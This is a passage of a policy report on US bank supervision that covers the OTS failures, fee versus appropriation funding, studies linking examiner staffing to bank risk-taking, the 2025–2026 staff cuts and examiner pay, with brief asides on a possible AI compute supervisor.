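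Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter to come under the OTS and then had to merge with Bank of America to avoid failure. The Treasury's inspector general found that the OTS had authorized and even directed the backdating of capital contributions to IndyMac and BankUnited from their parent companies. The backdating let the thrifts still call themselves "well capitalized".

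The OTS said in its defense that Washington Mutual had met the standard for a well-capitalized bank and had failed because depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in less than two weeks. The thrifts it supervised also had to concentrate on home loans to keep their charters, so a collapse in house prices was bound to hit them hardest. Many state banks that paid their federal supervisor no examination fee failed in the same years too. These points explain part of the damage, but not the backdating or why the agency let hundreds of known deficiencies go uncorrected.

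Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act. On July 21, 2011, 649 federal thrifts passed to the OCC and 59 state-chartered ones to the FDIC. Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, used the transfer to test whether the new supervisors were stricter. They compared the former OTS thrifts with commercial banks before and after the transfer, controlling for each bank's lasting characteristics and national economic conditions. The transfer was mandatory for healthy and weak thrifts alike.

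| Measure | Increase at former OTS thrifts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Provisions for loan losses | 0.018 |
| Nonperforming loans | 0.369 |
| Loans written off | 0.026 |

Each increase was 20 to 30 percent of the measure's average. The loans themselves probably had not suddenly gone bad, because the ratios changed sharply just after the transfer and the effect appeared whether or not local house prices had fallen steeply. One thrift holding company told investors that the OCC's way of classifying loans would make some loans harder to renew. The new supervisors also wrote tougher agreements with the thrifts, demanding better systems for rating risk and sometimes a review of whether senior managers were qualified.

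These results are strong evidence that the OTS had been lenient, but weak evidence that fees were the cause, because the OCC is also funded by fees. Most of the thrifts moved from one fee-funded supervisor to another and still faced stricter treatment. Thrifts that moved to the FDIC, which charges no examination fee, had increases in provisions and nonperforming loans similar to those at thrifts that moved to the OCC. If fees themselves made supervisors lenient, the thrifts that moved to the FDIC should have seen the bigger change. Only 59 thrifts moved to the FDIC, however, so the comparison could miss a modest difference.

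The OTS and the OCC were both funded by fees, but they differed in how much they depended on any one payer. Fees may therefore weaken independence when a few firms supply a large part of them. But the agencies also differed in their procedures, leaders and experience of commercial lending, and the OCC had good reason in 2011 to examine closely the banks whose previous supervisor had just been disgraced. Individual examiners were probably not the main difference, since 674 OTS employees transferred to the OCC and trained in its methods.

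Granja and Leuz found that, under stricter supervision, former OTS thrifts increased lending to small businesses by about 10 percent. The increase came mostly from thrifts with plenty of capital, while poorly capitalized ones cut this lending. Studying supervision during the financial crisis, Luck, Correia and Verner describe a trade-off in which stricter supervision lowers the FDIC's cost of dealing with failed banks but reduces credit. Local politicians and bankers can therefore have an honest reason to want a gentler supervisor, regardless of who funds it.

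Federal supervisors with their own secure funding were also slow to force corrections at three banks that failed in 2023. The main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve for Silicon Valley Bank and the FDIC for Signature Bank and First Republic. None of the three banks paid its federal supervisor for routine examinations, though they did pay fees to their state supervisors in California and New York. Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, notes that virtually everyone, including the agencies themselves, assigned considerable blame to supervision.

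Silicon Valley Bank was also connected to its supervisor through its chief executive, Greg Becker, who joined the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 2019. *A Regulator's Career Option* treats this as an example of how an industry can become close to its supervisors without paying them, but does not claim that his board seat caused the bank's failure.

### A fee that rewards harsh ratings

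The condition surcharge seems to reverse the fee argument, because the OCC collects more from a bank it rates poorly. If fees drive findings, the surcharge should push examiners toward low ratings.

Whether the OCC gains depends on the chance that the bank leaves. Let *s* be the surcharge as a share of the normal fee, *k* the number of years the bank would pay it, and *n* the number of years it would otherwise have gone on paying the normal fee. If the bank leaves at once with probability *p*, a downgrade raises the agency's expected income only when:

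(1 − p) × s × k > p × n, or p < (s × k) / (s × k + n)

Suppose a poor rating would last two years, and a bank that didn't leave over it would stay for ten. For a $10 billion bank, the surcharge is 50 percent, so the downgrade raises the supervisor's expected fee income if the chance of departure is below about 9 percent. For a $1 trillion bank, a cap limits the surcharge to about 13 percent of the normal fee, so the chance of departure must be below about 2.5 percent. The surcharge therefore does least to offset the fear of losing the largest banks, whose departure the supervisor fears most.

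Even this may overstate the reward, because the extra money might only cover the extra work. The agency also shows little sign of giving banks poor ratings to collect surcharges, since it rates nearly all of them 1 or 2.

The OTS also charged poorly rated thrifts higher fees, so it could have collected more from Washington Mutual by downgrading it earlier, but it did not. Either the agency cared more about keeping its largest payer than about a temporary increase in income, or money did not decide the rating. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fee argument, in which supervisors maximize the current year's income, but it does not rule out a longer-term fear of losing the bank.

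### Depending on legislators instead

The usual alternative to fees is an annual appropriation. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill, H.R. 850, that would have sent most federal fees to the Treasury and let Congress decide what each agency could spend. Firms would still pay, but an agency would not directly lose money when a firm left its supervision.

Funding supervisors by appropriation would also give elected representatives more control over them. Zaring (2023), in *Corporatist Foundations*, argues that American bank regulation is unchecked in almost every important way because the usual safeguards of administrative law, such as transparency and judicial review, hardly constrain it. An agency that sets its own fees also avoids the annual debate over its budget.

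The drawback is that banks can lobby legislators too. Research by Mihir Mehta, Allison Nicoletti and Wanli Zhao, described in the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, found a connection between big banks that stood to gain from lighter regulation and new branches in places that mattered to politicians. A branch brings jobs, and a legislator on a relevant committee might support lighter regulation in return. The evidence is circumstantial, but banks could plausibly influence legislators this way.

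Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, paid for their former supervisor through assessments, but it could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year. The companies could therefore lobby Congress over the size of the supervisor's budget. When Congress replaced the agency in 2008, it exempted the new one from annual appropriations.

Congress tried a different arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), created in 2010. The bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap originally set at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. Banks pay it no fees, and Congress does not vote on its budget each year.

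A group of payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows spending from the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024, the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation needs only a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. Congress does not have to renew the appropriation every year, but it can still change the amount.

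In July 2025, Congress cut the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a tax and budget law. The new rate would have lowered that fiscal year's cap from about $823 million to about $446 million. The bureau's leaders could also reduce its income without a vote. Earlier in 2025, its acting director, Russell Vought, had asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the coming quarter, saying that the bureau already had enough.

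In November 2025, the Justice Department advised that the Federal Reserve's "earnings" meant its profits, so the bureau could draw no money while the Federal Reserve was running losses. A federal judge rejected this reading at the end of December. In January 2026, Vought requested $145 million but maintained that the Justice Department was right. The bureau had entered 2026 with its legal right to permanent funding intact, but its cap was little more than half the old one and its director did not want to draw the money.

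None of this required a bank to withdraw a payment. Permanent funding protects a supervisor from an annual vote, but leaves it exposed to a determined majority in Congress and to hostile leaders of its own. Fee funding gives some protection against Congress, since cutting the OCC's assessments saves the Treasury nothing, but little against hostile leaders, because the Comptroller sets the fees.

### Hawke's fixed formula

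John D. Hawke Jr., Comptroller from 1998 to 2004, wanted to remove the difference in price between national and state charters. He objected that free federal examinations of state banks were a subsidy that let state supervisors compete for banks on price. Hawke proposed paying for the supervision of both national and state banks from the deposit insurance fund. A fixed formula would divide the money between the OCC and the states, so that the FDIC could not use the money to reward or punish another agency.

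Under the proposal, a bank would save nothing on supervision by changing its charter, and agencies would have to compete on the quality of their work. A formula that took banks' financial condition into account could also give supervisors more money in a crisis without charging the weakest banks for it.

State supervisors opposed the plan. Their departments answer to state governments, and they did not want to depend on a formula that Congress had written and could change. The plan would also leave less in the insurance fund for depositors, and banks would probably have to make up the difference through higher premiums. Agencies might feel less pressure to control their costs, since banks would no longer receive bills from their supervisors that they could object to.

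A formula could also preserve the incentive it was supposed to remove. If it divided the money according to the number and size of the banks each agency supervised, the OCC would still lose income when a large bank left. The bank would no longer have a financial reason to leave, but it might still do so for a gentler supervisor, and the OCC would still have a reason to prevent that.

Averaging assets over several years could soften this effect. With a five-year average, if a $1 trillion bank left the OCC, only a fifth of its assets would drop out of the OCC's side of the formula in the first year. The bank's new supervisor, however, would take on all of the work at once and wait five years for the full funding.

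## How the number of examiners affects what banks do

In September 1983, a regional office that supervised thrifts moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff resigned instead of moving. The thrifts they had overseen then took more risks than thrifts elsewhere. This episode is the clearest evidence that the number of supervisors affects what banks do. Simply comparing banks that have more examiners with banks that have fewer is misleading, because supervisors send more people to banks already in trouble. Examiners can therefore appear to cause bank failures.

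### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's thrifts. The one in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) treat its move to Dallas as a natural experiment, because the reasons for the move were unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Texas politicians and businesses had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Dallas had a bigger airport.

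The staff had only a few months' notice and meager relocation packages. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief. Nine of the eleven who moved were clerical or administrative staff. That left two supervisory agents for nearly 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. Each took half the territory, which included about 85 federally chartered thrifts as well as the state-chartered ones. Later in the decade, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

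In the thrift system, two groups shared the work that bank examiners now do. Examiners worked for a federal board in Washington and checked each thrift's books against the rules, but they could not ask for corrections. Supervisors, employed by the regional banks, judged the quality of loans and managers and pressed boards of directors to fix problems. The district lost most of its supervisors in the move, which also disrupted examinations. The number of examinations did not return to its earlier level until 1986. Hiring was slow, partly because the Reagan administration ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983. In fiscal 1984, the share of trainees among the district's examiners was about twice the national figure.

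Kandrac and Schlusche measured the result with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in other districts)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected thrifts everywhere, such as interest rates or the laws of 1980 and 1982 that let thrifts make riskier loans. It works only if the Dallas thrifts would have followed the same trend as the rest without the relocation. This assumption is plausible because the two groups' risky investments had moved in parallel before then. The comparison also leaves out state-chartered thrifts, so every thrift in it faced the same federal rules.

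The outcome was the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and investments in subsidiaries. After the move, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and the thrifts' own finances. The gap had widened to more than 7 points by the end of 1985.

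Five points was a lot for thrifts whose tangible net worth, which leaves out assets such as goodwill, averaged less than 1 percent of assets in the mid-1980s. At that average, a thrift with $100 million in assets would have had less than $1 million in tangible net worth. If it added $5 million of risky loans and lost a fifth of the money, the loss would have wiped out its tangible net worth.

Oil or the Texas property boom might also explain the increase in risk, since much of the district depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this by comparing thrifts across states. Arkansas and neighboring Missouri both produced little oil, but only Arkansas was in the Dallas district, and its thrifts took on more risk. Dallas-district thrifts also took on more risk than thrifts in other oil states, such as Oklahoma and Wyoming. Within the district, risk increased no more in Texas than in the other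 states.

They also ran a placebo test on commercial banks, which could make the same kinds of loans in the same places but had different supervisors. If the local economy had caused the change, these banks should have shown it too. But commercial banks that resembled the thrifts in size, capital, funding and location showed no effect.

Failed thrifts in the Dallas district also cost the insurance fund more. As a share of assets, the cost was about 48 percentage points higher than elsewhere, or about 30 points higher after adjusting for differences in the thrifts and their local economies. Delay was part of the reason, since failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed. The cost of commercial bank failures did not clearly differ between the district and elsewhere.

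In early 1986, ten of the other eleven districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week examination drive. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), they carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district had in all of 1985. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent over the previous year, and the drive led to 500 criminal referrals.

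The extra risk-taking stopped when the outside staff arrived. This is weaker evidence than the original increase, because the collapse in oil prices that winter might have ended the property lending anyway. The drive also depended on borrowing staff from other districts, and a single national compute supervisor would have no sister agency with people trained in the same work.

A later draft estimated that risky assets increased by about 7 points on average and that the loss of staff caused about 24 additional failures, costing $5.4 billion. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that the thrifts grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

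The study provides strong evidence that removing nearly all supervisors is dangerous, but much less evidence about the effect of removing a fifth of them. The district also lost its most experienced people at once, so the harm came from the loss of expertise as well as the drop in staff numbers. The firms affected were thinly capitalized and had just gained new powers.

### How the Federal Reserve divides its staff's time

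Smaller changes in staffing are harder to study, but they resemble today's cuts more closely. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used records of the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank holding company. In their model, supervisors have a fixed number of hours and divide them to keep the risk of distress as low as possible, giving some banks more weight than others. The chance that a bank becomes distressed in the following year is:

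probability of distress = Φ((risk − γ × supervision) / σ)

Here *risk* reflects the bank's choices, *supervision* is the attention it receives, and *γ* is how much each unit of attention helps. *σ* is the size of unpredictable shocks, and Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability.

To estimate *γ*, the researchers used three sources of differences in hours that did not come from a bank's own troubles. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need more. The largest bank in a district gets more attention than a bank of the same size in a district where it is not the largest. And some smaller, healthy banks are examined only every other year, so the hours spent on them rise and fall on a schedule set in advance.

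The results were similar across all three sources. Doubling the hours spent on a bank lowered its chance of failing or being rated 4 or 5 in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For banks already rated 4 or 5, it lowered the chance by 8 percentage points.

Larger banks need fewer supervisory resources for their size. A bank 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more for the same effect. If that relationship holds over a wide range, a bank ten times as large needs about four times the resources. In practice, it receives about ten times the hours, because supervisors worry more about the failure of a large bank. The OCC's fees fall between the two, with a $10 billion bank paying about 7.5 times as much as a $1 billion bank.

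Supervisors also spend more than three times as many hours on banks rated 4 or 5 as on banks rated 1. According to the model, even this is too little to minimize distress. A preference for watching safe banks weakens supervisors' response to risk by about 30 percent.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half but roughly halved the share devoted to smaller banks, so those banks received about a quarter less supervisory attention even though total staff grew. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift lowered risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones, making the average bank riskier. The shift may still have been right, because the failure of one large bank can do more harm than the failure of many small ones.

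The model also implies that if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with its 2014 staff, which was 50 percent larger, bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath. By this estimate, most of the distress would have remained even with the larger staff. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how supervisors would have used the extra people.

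### What examiners learn on site

If a bank's financial reports already contain most of what examiners conclude, an agency could replace many examiners with software. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested how far that premise holds. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023 and built a statistical model to predict each rating from the company's earlier ratings, finances and market prices.

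The model explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. An outsider could predict less, because the model includes earlier ratings, which are confidential and already contain what previous examiners learned. The remaining variation comes from new private information, the examiner's judgment and error.

To test whether examiners' departures from the predicted rating reflected information or error, Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at when those departures were largest. The average departure was 0.027 of a rating grade larger when examiners worked on site rather than remotely, and 0.033 smaller when their office was at least 50 miles from the bank. Both differences are small. The on-site effect came almost entirely from privately held banks, which publish less and have no share price to study. This pattern suggests that examiners add the most information at banks that outsiders know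 little about.

However, a larger departure does not necessarily make a rating better. Examiners who live near a bank might also know its managers and go easy on them. Some examiners are consistently harsher than others. Ratings also changed over time. They were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, toughest in 2014, and more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023.

A rating one grade tougher than predicted also led a bank to reduce its assets by 5.9 percent and raise its capital ratio by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. After an unexpectedly lenient rating, bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3 percent. The effects remained after the researchers allowed for each examiner's usual strictness, so banks were probably responding to more than an examiner's general strictness.

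Studies of the distance between banks and their supervisors have found similar effects. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that when an American bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same area. *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* (Shin, Washington University in St. Louis) found that when examinations became remote during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks far from their supervisor's field office took on riskier assets and became less cautious about preparing for losses.

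Neither case involved a large cut in the number of examiners. The cases suggest that an agency can weaken supervision by keeping its examiners away from banks, even if it employs as many as before.

### How early examiners see a failure coming

Examiners are useful only if they notice trouble in time to act. Correia and colleagues studied records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023 and found that ratings predict failure within a year very well. Ratings could identify about 75 percent of the banks that would fail while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the others. With a looser threshold that wrongly flagged about 5 percent of surviving banks, they caught close to 90 percent of failures.

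This partly reflects supervisors' own power, because they usually decide when to close a bank and give it a bad rating before they do. Over longer horizons, ratings predicted failure less well than simple financial measures. About half of the ratings in the five years before failure were still 1 or 2, compared with only 7 percent in the last year.

Troubled banks use up examiners' time quickly. The table shows how examinations change as failure approaches.

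| Group of banks | Average days between examinations | Average length of an examination, in days | Share led by a federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 415 | 31 | 60% |
| Within five years of failure | 256 | 44 | 75% |
| Within one year of failure | 177 | 51 | 87% |

By these averages, an ordinary bank spends about 27 days a year under examination, and a bank in its last year spends about 105. These are calendar days, not staff hours, but they suggest how a wave of failures can overwhelm an agency staffed for normal times. Correia and colleagues report that this happened in the 2008 crisis, when supervisors had to devote most of their resources to banks they had already identified as troubled.

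That shortage helped the researchers measure the effect of strict supervision. Because state and federal examiners took turns, some state banks had the stricter federal examiners early in the crisis by chance and stayed under closer scrutiny afterward. These banks recognized more losses and paid lower dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, an increase nearly as large as the average failure rate, but those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. Most of the extra failures were banks that the stricter supervisors closed but less strict ones would have allowed to continue.

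Examinations also improve the information that everyone else relies on, because banks often correct their published accounts soon after examiners visit. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its equity downward and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. An agency that examines troubled banks less often would therefore have less reliable reports to study between visits.

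### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American agencies are now cutting their supervisory staff by more than ordinary turnover would, but by less than the staffing collapse in Little Rock. The OCC had the equivalent of 3,618 full-time staff in fiscal 2024. It expected 2,767 in fiscal 2026, a fall of about 24 percent in two years, and 2,754 in 2027. These totals include lawyers, economists and support staff as well as examiners.

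The number of employees assigned to supervision fell from 3,090 in fiscal 2025 to an estimated 2,455 in 2026. The agency oversees $16.7 trillion in bank assets, so the average per supervision employee rose from about $5.4 billion to about $6.8 billion. The agency's savings exceed a year's spending, so a lack of money did not force the cuts. It planned to spend $141 million less on staff in 2026 but $43 million more on everything else, including outside services and equipment.

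The Federal Reserve's cut is about 30 percent, but it applies to a smaller group. In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink from nearly 500 authorized posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Banking Dive reported that she hoped to do this mainly through departures, retirements and voluntary buyouts.

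Most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work at its twelve regional Reserve Banks, not in that division. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 2,300 examiners across the Federal Reserve. The division sets policy for them and oversees their work, so the cut may slow decisions about large banks more than it reduces visits to small ones. The cut is also measured in authorized posts, some of which may have been vacant.

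The FDIC had about 6,300 employees in 2024, but it does not publish a separate figure for examiners. In spring 2025 it told staff it planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, roughly a fifth of its workforce. Many FDIC employees handle failed banks and deposit insurance, so the effect on examinations depends on which jobs it cuts.

The agencies are also reducing examiners' work. As of January 2026, the OCC no longer requires community bank examinations that were mandatory only under its own policies, not under a law or regulation (OCC, 2026). In September, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said he was limiting the number of days examiners could spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026).

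After a staff cut, an agency can still send a large team to a bank it is worried about, but a firm day limit would restrict the team even when the agency had people to spare. A bank that was slow to produce documents might also use up some of the allowed days. The damage would depend on how readily the OCC granted exceptions, especially for banks in poor condition.

Lengthening the gap between examinations at some small banks saves less time than it might seem. Up to 188 more banks may qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). A bank that switches has two examinations every three years instead of three. If all 188 switched, the three federal agencies and the states would carry out about 63 fewer examinations a year.

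These are also among the safer banks, since they must still meet the existing tests of capital, management, ratings and enforcement history (Gayed, 2026, *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*). Even so, the change may do some harm. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu compared banks on either side of a legal cutoff for examination frequency and found that banks examined more often had fewer loan losses and late payments, according to a summary by Kandrac and Schlusche.

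The estimates based on the Federal Reserve's hours give a rough idea of what the OCC's cut might do. If doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its yearly chance of severe stress by 2.3 percentage points, simple proportion suggests that cutting them by a fifth would raise it by about 0.5 points. If the OCC made that cut at all of its roughly 1,000 institutions, there would be about five more cases a year.

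This is only an illustration. The estimate comes from holding companies supervised by a different agency, over a period that included a severe crisis, so the effect in calm years is probably smaller. The illustration also assumes that the OCC is cutting useful and useless work equally, though its leaders say it is not.

### The argument over the cuts

Gould and Bowman argue that examiners have spent too much time on matters that do not make banks safer. In an August 2026 speech published by the OCC (2026), Gould said the agency had dropped work not required by law or regulation, so that examiners could spend more time on the risks that matter. The Federal Reserve has similarly told its examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to faults in procedures and documents (*Supervision and Regulation Report*, 2026).

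The research partly supports this argument. If supervisors spend too many hours on safe banks, as Eisenbach and colleagues estimate, a smaller staff focused on risky banks could prevent as much distress as a larger one without that focus. Correia and colleagues also found a drawback to strict supervision, which reduced lending during the 2008 crisis. *Bank Supervision*, a review of the field by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), found that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but that researchers agree less about its drawbacks.

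Gould also blames heavy supervision for the decline of community banks. He said in a November 2026 speech that almost half of them had closed since the financial crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026). But the number of American banks has been falling since the 1980s, mostly through mergers, so supervision can explain only part of the decline. In the same speech, Gould said the OCC had approved 28 charter applications in two years and had several dozen more to consider, so examiners will probably have more work.

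Critics doubt that the agencies can cut so many people without losing useful work. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, in November 2025 to ask for details of the plan. She objected that the cuts came while regulators were also lowering capital requirements and weakening stress tests (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In a press release, she warned of more big bank failures and taxpayer bailouts. Former regulators told Central Banking that losing so many staff might make the division less efficient (*Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*).

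In a speech that same month, Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post before her, warned that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before dangerous risks had built up. His point fits the evidence that ratings already give little warning several years ahead. Examiners who look only for material financial harm may find it easily once loans have gone bad, but by then the bank has fewer ways to recover.

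Warren's point about capital matters because a bank with plenty of capital can survive mistakes that its examiners miss. The Dallas thrifts had almost none. At the end of 2025, American banks had common equity of about 13 percent of their risk-weighted assets, according to the Federal Reserve. That is a different measure from the thrifts' net worth, but today's banks clearly have much more capital. The staff cuts are therefore less dangerous than the Little Rock resignations were, but they would become more dangerous if capital also fell.

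The cuts are too recent to judge by their results. Loans that escape scrutiny usually take years to go bad, and few banks fail in good times whether or not examiners do their jobs. An early sign of the cuts' effect would be whether examiners still return promptly to check that banks have fixed the problems found in earlier examinations.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

The failures of March 2023 are some evidence for both sides, because staffing played a different part at each bank. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors then rushed to withdraw. The Federal Reserve had given the bank a composite rating of 2, which makes it a rare exception to the pattern that Correia and colleagues found.

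Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023. The review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, examiners had issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, the cash it would need if depositors left. Supervisors began preparing an informal enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on the ones they identified.

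More examiners might have helped with the first problem. According to the review, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. But the second problem was mainly about decisions. The supervisors already had a long list of faults, as the OTS did at Washington Mutual, and a larger team could have found more faults without anyone acting on them.

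Supporters of the cuts can also argue that examiners with fewer minor matters to pursue would have concentrated on the main danger. Many of the findings concerned governance, technology and other controls, while the bank failed because of interest rates and nervous depositors. This argument is plausible, but supervisors were slow to force a correction even on the liquidity findings, which concerned the danger that destroyed the bank. Poor governance also helps explain why the bank's managers let the risk grow.

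The shortage of examiners was more serious at Signature Bank in New York. The FDIC's own review found that since 2020 an average of 40 percent of large-bank examination positions in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary employees. The vacancies affected the quality of examinations and delayed some of them. But the shortage was only part of the explanation. The FDIC mostly blamed the bank's managers, who had relied on uninsured deposits without planning for a run, and it also concluded that it should have escalated its own concerns sooner.

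The FDIC, Signature's supervisor, had created the vacant positions and had money to pay for them, but it had not found enough permanent examiners to fill them. The jobs were in one of the country's most expensive cities, where banks were competing for the same people.

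## Examiner pay and the path to a commission

The FDIC could not fill its New York vacancies quickly because a new examiner needs years of training before leading an examination. At the end of that training, the agency grants a commission, which certifies that the examiner has passed its tests and may lead a team. The agency pays for the training, but banks also value the skills it teaches, so supervisors have to weigh the cost of training replacements against the cost of keeping their current examiners.

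### Who sets examiners' pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades and a ceiling of just under $200,000, even in the most expensive cities. Congress exempted the bank supervisors from it. The OCC has its own nine-band scale and can pay considerably more. Its *National Bank Examiner (Problem Bank Specialist)* (2026), a vacancy notice for a post in Washington, lists a salary of $135,550 to $251,879.

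The 1989 law that created the Office of Thrift Supervision also limits how far the agencies can use this freedom to compete with each other. Its pay provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Comparability in compensation schedules* (2019), requires the FDIC, the OCC and five other financial agencies to tell one another and Congress what they pay. They must also "seek to maintain" comparable pay and benefits. The current U.S. Code puts the same duty on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

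The provision discourages the OCC and the FDIC from bidding against each other for the same examiners. Each agency only has to seek comparable pay, not achieve equal pay. The provision compares agencies with each other, not with banks, so if banks raised salaries sharply, every agency could fall behind them and still comply.

The Federal Reserve is not on the list. Its twelve Reserve Banks hire their own examiners, who are not civil servants. A new US agency supervising AI compute would normally start on the General Schedule unless Congress exempted it too.

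### What the OCC pays its examiners

A new OCC examiner earns a base salary of $58,000, according to the agency's recruitment page *Entry-Level Bank Examiner*, which lists rates from January 2025. The OCC adds a locality payment of between 2.69 percent in small cities and 45.06 percent in San Francisco. The table shows the OCC's estimates of how total pay grows in three places.

| Stage | Alexandria, Minnesota | Washington, DC | New York |
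|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $59,560 | $72,918 | $83,416 |
| Year 1, first promotion | $66,827 | $81,814 | $93,592 |
| Year 3 | $74,586 | $91,313 | $104,459 |
| Year 4 | $80,743 | $98,851 | $113,083 |
| Year 6, commission | $98,541 | $120,641 | $138,010 |

An examiner's pay rises by about 65 percent between the first day and the commission. The first promotion adds 10 percent to base pay, and the examiner can earn further increases of 5 percent in years 3 and 4 for gaining skills or taking on more responsibility. Annual merit raises also contribute. The largest increase comes at the end, so a trainee who leaves in year 5 misses it.

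Trainees are in bands III and IV of the OCC's pay scale, commissioned examiners in band V and senior examiners in band VI. In 2026, band VI ran from $107,819 to $200,349 before locality pay, according to CareerBuilder's *National Bank Examiner* listing (2026). The OCC's *Deputy Comptroller* (2026), a notice for an executive post in band VIII, gives a range of $176,282 to $319,800.

The OCC's pay scale has not kept up with inflation. Morrow (2022) listed a starting base salary of $54,000 in *Assistant National Bank Examiner*, a notice for students at the University of Central Arkansas. By January 2025, that salary had risen about 7 percent, while consumer prices had risen about 12 percent. In 2008, the OCC paid senior examiners $78,700 to $146,400 before locality pay. Both ends of that range have since risen 37 percent, while prices have risen by roughly half. Promotions can still raise an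 individual examiner's pay faster than inflation, but a new recruit today starts with less buying power than one hired in early 2022.

### Comparing examiners' pay with bank pay

Banks hire former examiners to check loans, run compliance departments and deal with supervisors. Bank and examiner salaries are hard to compare directly because a "compliance" job at a bank can mean anything from reviewing flagged transactions to running a department of hundreds. The fairest comparison for a commissioned examiner is a bank job that needs someone who can lead a review and defend its conclusions to senior managers. Such jobs may also include bonuses or shares, which published salary ranges leave out.

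Benefits make the agencies' offer better than it looks from salary alone. In fiscal 2025, the OCC spent 45 cents on benefits for every dollar it spent on pay. At that rate, a newly commissioned examiner in Washington with a salary of $120,641 costs the agency about $175,000. A hypothetical bank whose benefits cost 30 percent of salary would have to offer a salary of about $135,000, or 12 percent more than the OCC's, to match that total. However, a young examiner may not value a pension at what it costs the employer.

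The agencies are probably most competitive for people early in their careers and least competitive for senior specialists. A 2026 notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, caps total pay for a senior OCC examiner at $311,400. Banks have no such cap and can raise one person's pay without changing a scale that covers thousands.

### The OCC's average salary

The OCC's accounts give a simple average for the whole agency. In fiscal 2025, it spent $634.8 million on pay for the equivalent of 3,482 full-time staff:

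$634,804,000 ÷ 3,482 = $182,310

Benefits added another $82,000 or so per person, for a total of about $264,500.

The average salary is about three times a trainee's starting pay in Minnesota and well above a newly commissioned examiner's pay even in New York. It covers executives and support staff as well as examiners, in both cheap and expensive cities. An agency with mostly mid-career staff could have the same average as one split between trainees and highly paid veterans, but many retirements at once would harm the second agency much more.

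Changes in the average can mislead too. The OCC's estimates imply that average pay will rise 7 percent to about $196,000 in fiscal 2026, a year when the agency expected to lose a fifth of its staff. Annual raises explain part of the increase, but the average also rises when an agency stops hiring trainees, even if nobody gets a raise. A compute supervisor could use this kind of average to estimate its total payroll, but it would need the pay bands to know what to offer a particular recruit.

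### How examiners earn a commission

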